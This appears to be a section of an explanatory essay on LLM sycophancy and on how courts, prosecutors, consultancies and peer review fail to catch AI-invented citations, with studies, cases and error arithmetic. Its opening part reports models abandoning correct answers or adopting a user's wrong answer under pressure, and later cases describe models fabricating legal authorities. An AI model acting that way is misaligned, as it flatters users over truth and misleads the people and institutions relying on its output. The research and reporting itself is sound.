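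To check for circularity, Baxi removed the fourth turn from the accuracy figures. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the link doesn't come from counting that turn twice. But accuracy on the other turns remains in the denominator, and the correlation is still negative. Coherence scores may also contribute, since replies score higher for addressing the question. A model that says the expert doesn't exist might lose points for not assessing the expert's view.

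The models labelled "brittle" gave fluent but inaccurate replies about 6% of the time, compared with 14% for those labelled "robust". Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest robustness score but also the lowest rate of such replies, at 1.5%. A user worried about convincing errors would rank the models in nearly the opposite order, so the test is not good evidence that GPT-5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 is fragile.

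### Stability as a measure of confidence

If a model holds an answer firmly, a challenge should be less likely to change it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with about 760,000 replayed conversations. The study ran each conversation with and without the user's challenge and measured the difference, to exclude changes the models would have made anyway.

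Researchers sampled each model's verdict 21 times on each of 240 short moral stories, without any pressure. A user's contrary opinion had an effect on the flip rate about 40 points larger when those verdicts were close to evenly split than when all 21 agreed. Agreement among samples therefore helps predict which answers a challenge will change, but it doesn't guarantee stability. A contrary opinion still raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 17.5 points on stories where its 21 verdicts were unanimous.

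Stability also depended on the kind of challenge. A contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points, while a mild objection that offered no alternative raised it by 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate rose by 13 and 22 points respectively. Across ten of the models, stability rankings under opinions and under objections were almost unrelated, so a single stability score is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a different challenge. The moral stories have no agreed right answers, so these flips can't be classed as changes for better or worse. On arithmetic questions, which have right answers, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new work.

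*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examines errors that survive a challenge. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to 81 trivia questions and kept them when asked again. Asking further, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of the errors, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the right answer fixed 75–95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a plausible wrong answer also overturned many correct answers, so the model often followed the user's answer whether or not it was true.

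The same experiment compared stability with a probe that Tran had trained to predict whether the model's first answers were right. On those persistent errors, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 distinct questions when the model repeated its wrong answer. The probe was tracking whether the model kept its answer rather than whether the answer was right. This result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but it didn't hold for four other models. In the same conversations, Qwen's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy was rising, while the probability of its answer's tokens often rose.

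These conversations used short answers, which may partly explain why asking again corrected so few errors. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers that models abandon and the wrong ones they correct, and finds that the balance depends on how much the model may write before answering. When a model has room to reason first, even a challenge that contains no information can lead it to correct itself.

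A test of stubbornness needs cases where the model should change its answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds user pressure, a passage supporting a different answer, or both. It counts giving in to pressure as sycophancy and keeping the original answer despite the passage as stubbornness. But the passages are deliberately counterfactual, so a model is scored well for following them even when its original answer was true.

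The newest models do well at defending correct work. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents a correct solution to an engineering problem and insists that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 76.0%. All three confirmed correct solutions more often than they solved the same problems themselves; Luna solved only 64.5%. This may be because checking a solution is easier than finding one. But every solution in this part of the test was correct, so a model that approved every solution it was given would have scored 100%.

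## How institutions lose the ability to tell sound claims from unsound

A human reviewer who approves everything, like a model that approves every solution, seems reliable as long as the documents are sound. Institutions protect themselves by having several people check a claim and keeping a record that others can follow.

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, distinguish institutions such as law and journalism from the organisations that practise them, such as courts and newspapers. Institutions in this sense are shared norms, for example that a newspaper corrects its mistakes. Organisations put the norms into practice by giving people roles, so that somebody has to answer for a failure. Four steps do most of the work of sorting claims:

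1. Authorship. A named person makes the claim and stands to lose if it turns out to be careless.
2. Review. Someone else examines it before the institution acts on it.
3. Records. Citations and files show where the claim came from, so a stranger can check it later.
4. Correction. When somebody finds an error, the institution amends the record and tells the people who relied on it.

A barrister's written argument goes through all four. She signs it, a solicitor reads it, its citations lead to published judgments, and her opponent or the judge can expose its mistakes.

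### What AI text does to each step

A signature gives readers some reason to trust a document because the signer has something to lose if it is wrong. A trainee lawyer who invents a court case, for example, risks their career. That assurance is weaker when a model writes the draft, because the model faces no penalty for inventing a case and the person who signs may not know which sentences were guesses.

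Review suffers because text now takes much less effort to produce than to check. In November 2026, the president of the Law Society of England and Wales complained that commercial AI produces 60 rambling pages where a lawyer using their own judgement writes three, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's summary of a Guardian investigation. These are a campaigner's round numbers, but at that ratio a reviewer with time to check 60 pages could check 20 lawyer-written documents or one AI-generated one.

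Busy reviewers used to save time by judging a document partly on its form, and AI takes this shortcut away. Suppose 80% of the memos that reach a manager are careful work. In the past, 90% of the careful memos and 30% of the careless ones were polished, so a polished memo had a 92% chance of being careful (0.72/0.78) and an unpolished one only 36%. If everyone now uses AI to polish their memos, a polished memo has an 80% chance of being careful, the same as any memo picked at random. The memos are as careful as before, but the manager can no longer use polish to sort them. Treated as a confidence score, polish had an AUROC of 0.80 and now has one of 0.50.

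Citations have lost value in the same way. Somebody who cited a court judgment had usually looked it up, because inventing a convincing reference took effort and was risky. A model can invent one in a second, with a plausible name, year, court and number. Citations are still easy to check, but the presence of one is no longer a sign that anyone has.

Errors that survive the first three steps can return as references. For example, a Cureus paper cited bixonimania as a real condition. Courts have a similar problem because a judge who condemns an invented case usually has to name it, which puts the name into a genuine judgment. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent these invented cases.

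A draft of Hartzog and Silbey's own essay contains a milder example. It calls hallucinations "a mathematical inevitability" and cites a Computerworld article whose headline attributes that view to OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues, whose paper prompted such headlines, explicitly reject it. A reader who checks the footnote will find a real article that supports the sentence, and will have to read the paper itself to find the mistake. This kind of error can happen without AI, but AI summaries of summaries will presumably make it more common.

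### The arithmetic of shared error

Adding more checks can reduce the number of false citations that get through. If three checks each miss 20% of false citations and fail independently, the probability that all three miss a given one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. On average, 8 out of 1,000 false citations get through.

The calculation holds only if the checkers work independently. If all three ask the same model whether the case exists and get the same answer, the second and third checks catch nothing more and 200 get through.

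Most real arrangements lie somewhere in between. Let m be the share of false citations that each check misses, and let s be the share that every check misses for a common reason. Outside that share the checks fail independently, each with probability q. Then

$$q = \frac{m-s}{1-s}, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ miss}) = s + (1-s)\,q^{k}$$

With m at 20%, the number of false citations that survive out of 1,000 is:

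| Share that every check misses | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 2% | 200 | 53 | 26 |
| 10% | 200 | 111 | 101 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the third row, only half of each checker's misses have a common cause, yet about 100 false citations get past three checks, and about as many would get past thirty. In the second row, even a small overlap more than triples the number that get past three checks. So it is usually better to replace one check with a different kind than to add another of the same kind.

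*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, is a real example of the bottom row. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the lawyers in a personal injury claim filed an argument citing at least six judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had persisted instead of correcting the record. A search of a court database would have settled the matter, because whether a case appears there doesn't depend on how plausible it sounds.

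Specialist legal software is a better check than a chatbot, but it also hallucinates. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering, though those tools are no longer current. Meta's study of LLM judges found a separate problem with using a language model as a reviewer, which is that a persistent author may argue it out of a correct verdict.

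People also share errors. Three partners who each glance at a model's citation and think it looks right are making the same judgement from the same evidence, and a model can generate a citation that looks right even when it is wrong.

### Invented cases in court

The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council for not housing him while it reviewed its decision on his case. A barrister instructed by a law centre had signed his written grounds, so at least two professionals could have checked them. The grounds cited five cases that don't exist. The solicitors called these "minor citation errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). The judge who first heard the case couldn't determine whether AI had produced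 them.

The same grounds misdescribed a real law, stating that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, when the section says the council "may" do so. This error is harder to catch than an invented case because a program that checks whether the section exists would miss it, and only someone who reads the section will notice.

In the second case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client was in turn relying on the solicitor to know the law, so no one reviewed the research.

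The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. It compared this with the existing duty to check a trainee's work. It listed warnings that professional bodies had published since October 2023 and said there was "no shortage" of guidance. The guidance hadn't worked, so the court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures as well. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, observes that the problem has also persisted in the United States, despite court orders and ethics training. Telling lawyers to check their research doesn't give anyone else a way to notice when they haven't.

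A case from October 2026 shows how an invented authority can pass a formal review. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) summarises the judgment. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had charged a boy over an alleged offence committed when he was 11, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. The case went through these steps:

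1. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue and wrote up her reasons. The record referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that doesn't exist.
2. On 27 April the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision.
3. On 7 October the CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers.
4. The lawyers looked for the case and found that there was no such authority.

UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court* reports, citing the Guardian, that CPS policy barred staff from using AI to make legal decisions and required a person to review its output. The Guardian understood that the false citation came from an AI summary in a web search. Such a policy is easy to overlook when the AI text appears at the top of an ordinary search page, and the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI. A second prosecutor reviewed the decision, presumably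 without looking up the authority behind it. The error stayed in the file for more than five months, until it reached people who had the means and a strong reason to check.

The judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. The service had made such a mistake before. In July, LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reported two invented cases in CPS submissions to the High Court.

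### Is the problem growing?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of court decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a real issue. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Quarterly counts fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

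The fall may be partly due to delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, about 230 of the older cases were found later, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow too. On the other hand, more lawyers use AI each year, so a steady number of cases would mean fewer errors per use. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

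A larger uncertainty is how many invented citations go undetected, since the database records only the errors that courts identified. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) suggests that the total would be small compared with all litigation even if undetected citations were included, but describes the undetected ones as the real danger.

LawDistrict, a legal services company, classified 3,609 errors in court cases involving AI hallucinations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A database lookup can catch an invented citation and a text search can catch a false quotation, but someone has to read the case to catch a misdescription. As lookups become routine, misdescriptions will make up a growing share of the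 errors that remain.

### A consultancy report and a scientific conference

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The firm had reviewed the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients, and the employment department had accepted and published its report. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist, including a book outside his colleague's field that was attributed to her. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system.

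Both the firm and the department could have looked up the references, but evidently neither did so effectively. Rudge caught the error because he knew the supposed author's work, which let him check more than whether the footnote looked right. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed, much as the High Court said of the CPS decision. That may well be true, but if removing the false references changes nothing, they never supported the conclusions and only made the report look better supported than it was.

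In peer review, other specialists assess a scientific paper before it is published. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That is roughly 1% of the papers, and each had passed several reviewers. Reviewers mainly assess methods and results and have little time to look up dozens of references. A false reference doesn't make a paper's experiments wrong, but it casts doubt on how carefully its authors checked the rest.

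### Do people catch AI errors?

These cases show that people sometimes miss errors, but an experiment is needed to show how often. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only sound recommendations.

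If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 62% on them, so they resisted much of the bad advice but far from all of it. The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether AI helps doctors overall. It does show that training in AI doesn't ensure that a person will reliably catch its errors.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether the wording of a model's explanations helps people judge which of its answers are right. People read the model's answers and explanations, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's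 estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with an AI search system. When the system used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more answers right.

Expressed uncertainty can help people if it matches how reliable the model actually is. Current models don't consistently achieve this by themselves, since Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge can correspond to quite different levels of confidence in different subjects.

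Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported thinking less critically about its output. This suggests that trust in AI reduces checking, but it is weaker evidence than the trials because it is a correlation in self-reports.

### How to test an institution

A direct way to test an institution is to plant errors in documents and count how many its reviewers find. Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave British Medical Journal reviewers papers that each contained nine major deliberate errors. On the first paper the reviewers found fewer than three on average, and training improved this only slightly. This weakness in peer review long predates language models. Like tests of models, a test of reviewers needs some sound documents as well as flawed ones. The testers also have to keep a list of the planted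 errors and remove them afterwards.

An auditor can check references without planting errors, by picking some at random and looking each one up. If all 50 references in a sample are genuine, the true share of false ones could still be as high as about 6% (at the 95% confidence level). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 references with no false ones among them. Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined many such audits of medical journals and found that about 17% of citations misrepresented the work they cited. AI can't have caused most of these errors, so the older system had weaknesses too.

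Two auditors can also estimate how many errors both of them missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a set of documents contains 100 false references and each auditor finds 80. If they work independently, they will have about 64 in common, and the estimated total is

$$\frac{80 \times 80}{64} = 100$$

which correctly implies that some are still missing. If both auditors use the same model, they may find the same 80. The estimate is then 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, and the audit wrongly suggests that nothing is left to find. Shared error therefore lets mistakes through and also hides them from anyone who tries to count them.

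One way to test the correction step is to measure how long a retraction takes to reach the people who rely on the work. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed a clinical trial report that its journal had retracted for falsified data. Eleven years after the retraction, papers were still citing the report, and 96% of the post-retraction citations the researchers could examine didn't mention the retraction. An AI system that reads those papers would find many that treat the trial as sound.

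Institutions that make forecasts can test them with the scores developed for weather services. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were very good at separating events that occurred from those that didn't, and were somewhat underconfident. Of these tests, this one most closely matches the definition of epistemic fragility, since it measures whether an institution's stated confidence is higher for its claims that turn out to be true. It works only where claims come with probabilities and the outcome becomes known, which rules out most legal opinions and consultancy reports.

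Each of these methods has been used for years in at least one field, but few studies compare the same institution before and after it adopts AI.

### Does AI erode institutions or improve them?

Hartzog and Silbey believe the damage follows from the way AI systems work, even when people use them as intended. Their essay makes three main arguments:

- AI undermines expertise, because people who hand over a task lose the skill to do it and to judge it.
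- It short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which someone might stop, object or have second thoughts.
- It isolates people from colleagues, and so weakens the trust and the habit of argument that institutions need.

The essay relies mostly on sociological theory, along with some surveys and news reports. In one survey of workers who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work than it saves, 50% came to see the sender as less capable and 42% as less trustworthy. The essay also cites reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, made up studies. This evidence shows harm in particular places, but it falls far short of supporting the essay's conclusion that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions".

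The argument about expertise is also hard to test as stated, because either result counts against AI. If AI is wrong, its errors burden the institution, and if it is right, people lose their skills. But an institution could test the claim about skills fairly cheaply. If the claim is true, reviewers who work with AI for a year should find fewer planted errors without it than they did before.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026. His main objection, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, is that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work rather than as they are. He also asks them to consider where AI might reduce existing failings. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI help is often no help. The figures for medical citations and peer review support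 his general point about which baseline to use.

The court data support both sides. LawDistrict found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. These are the people Perlman has in mind, but they are also the least able to recognise an invented case. Their opponents and the judge are left to do the checking.

Perlman, who defends AI, disclosed that Claude had been "exceptionally helpful" in drafting his reply, but that he had written the footnotes and citations mostly himself. Paul Horwitz notes this in a review of both works for the legal journal Jotwell, where he describes the dispute as one between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and a precautionary approach to a possible catastrophe. Horwitz adds that commitment to institutions was declining before AI, and compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire.

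The best evidence that AI use can go along with better checking comes from existing tools. Hicks explains that the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. Charlotin has also built a reference checker, and GPTZero's software found citations that several human reviewers had missed. These tools are promising because they check citations against outside records, so they don't share the errors of the model that wrote them. However, their makers have an interest in their success, and none of these examples measures how many errors the tools miss.

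*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. It warns that people may stop thinking for themselves and that AI systems and humans may increasingly draw on each other's output, which is close to Hartzog and Silbey's concern. But it also concludes that AI could bring unprecedented improvements in how societies form beliefs, though not by default. Much depends on how institutions use the time AI saves. If a law firm drafts a document in one hour instead of ten, it can spend two of the nine hours saved reading every case the document cites, or it can use all nine to draft more documents.
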